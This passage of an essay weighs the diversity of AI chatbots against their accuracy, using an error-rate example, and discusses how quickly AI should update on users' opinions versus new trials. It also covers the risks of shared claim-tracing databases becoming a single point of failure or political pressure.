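The hardest conflict is between variety and accuracy. Suppose everyone uses one chatbot that is right on 90 per cent of questions. Everyone hears the same mistake on the other 10 per cent. Suppose instead that people split equally among three chatbots that are each right on only 80 per cent of questions, with independent errors. Each person hears twice as many mistakes, but all three chatbots are wrong on just 0.8 per cent of questions, so somebody nearly always hears the right answer.

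Hodel and West reply that promoting variety doesn't mean endorsing inferior models, because there are several legitimate ideas of what makes AI beneficial. That is true of values and style, but a patient who asks whether a drug works is worse off with a less accurate model. It would be fairer to give patients the most accurate answer available and use varied models where people compare their outputs, such as peer review, grant panels and the search for neglected hypotheses.

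Another conflict is over how quickly an AI should update. Revision triggers are meant to make it update quickly, but Acemoglu and colleagues found that an AI that learns from people's beliefs is safer when it updates slowly. A developer can do both by having the AI learn slowly from users' opinions and quickly from new trials.

Shared tools would save money but could recreate the monoculture. If every developer relied on one database to trace claims and flag retractions, a mistake in it would reach all their chatbots at once, and a government that wanted to change their answers would need to pressure only one organisation. Several databases would avoid this but would duplicate work and, as with several evaluating bodies, give political groups more places to gain influence.
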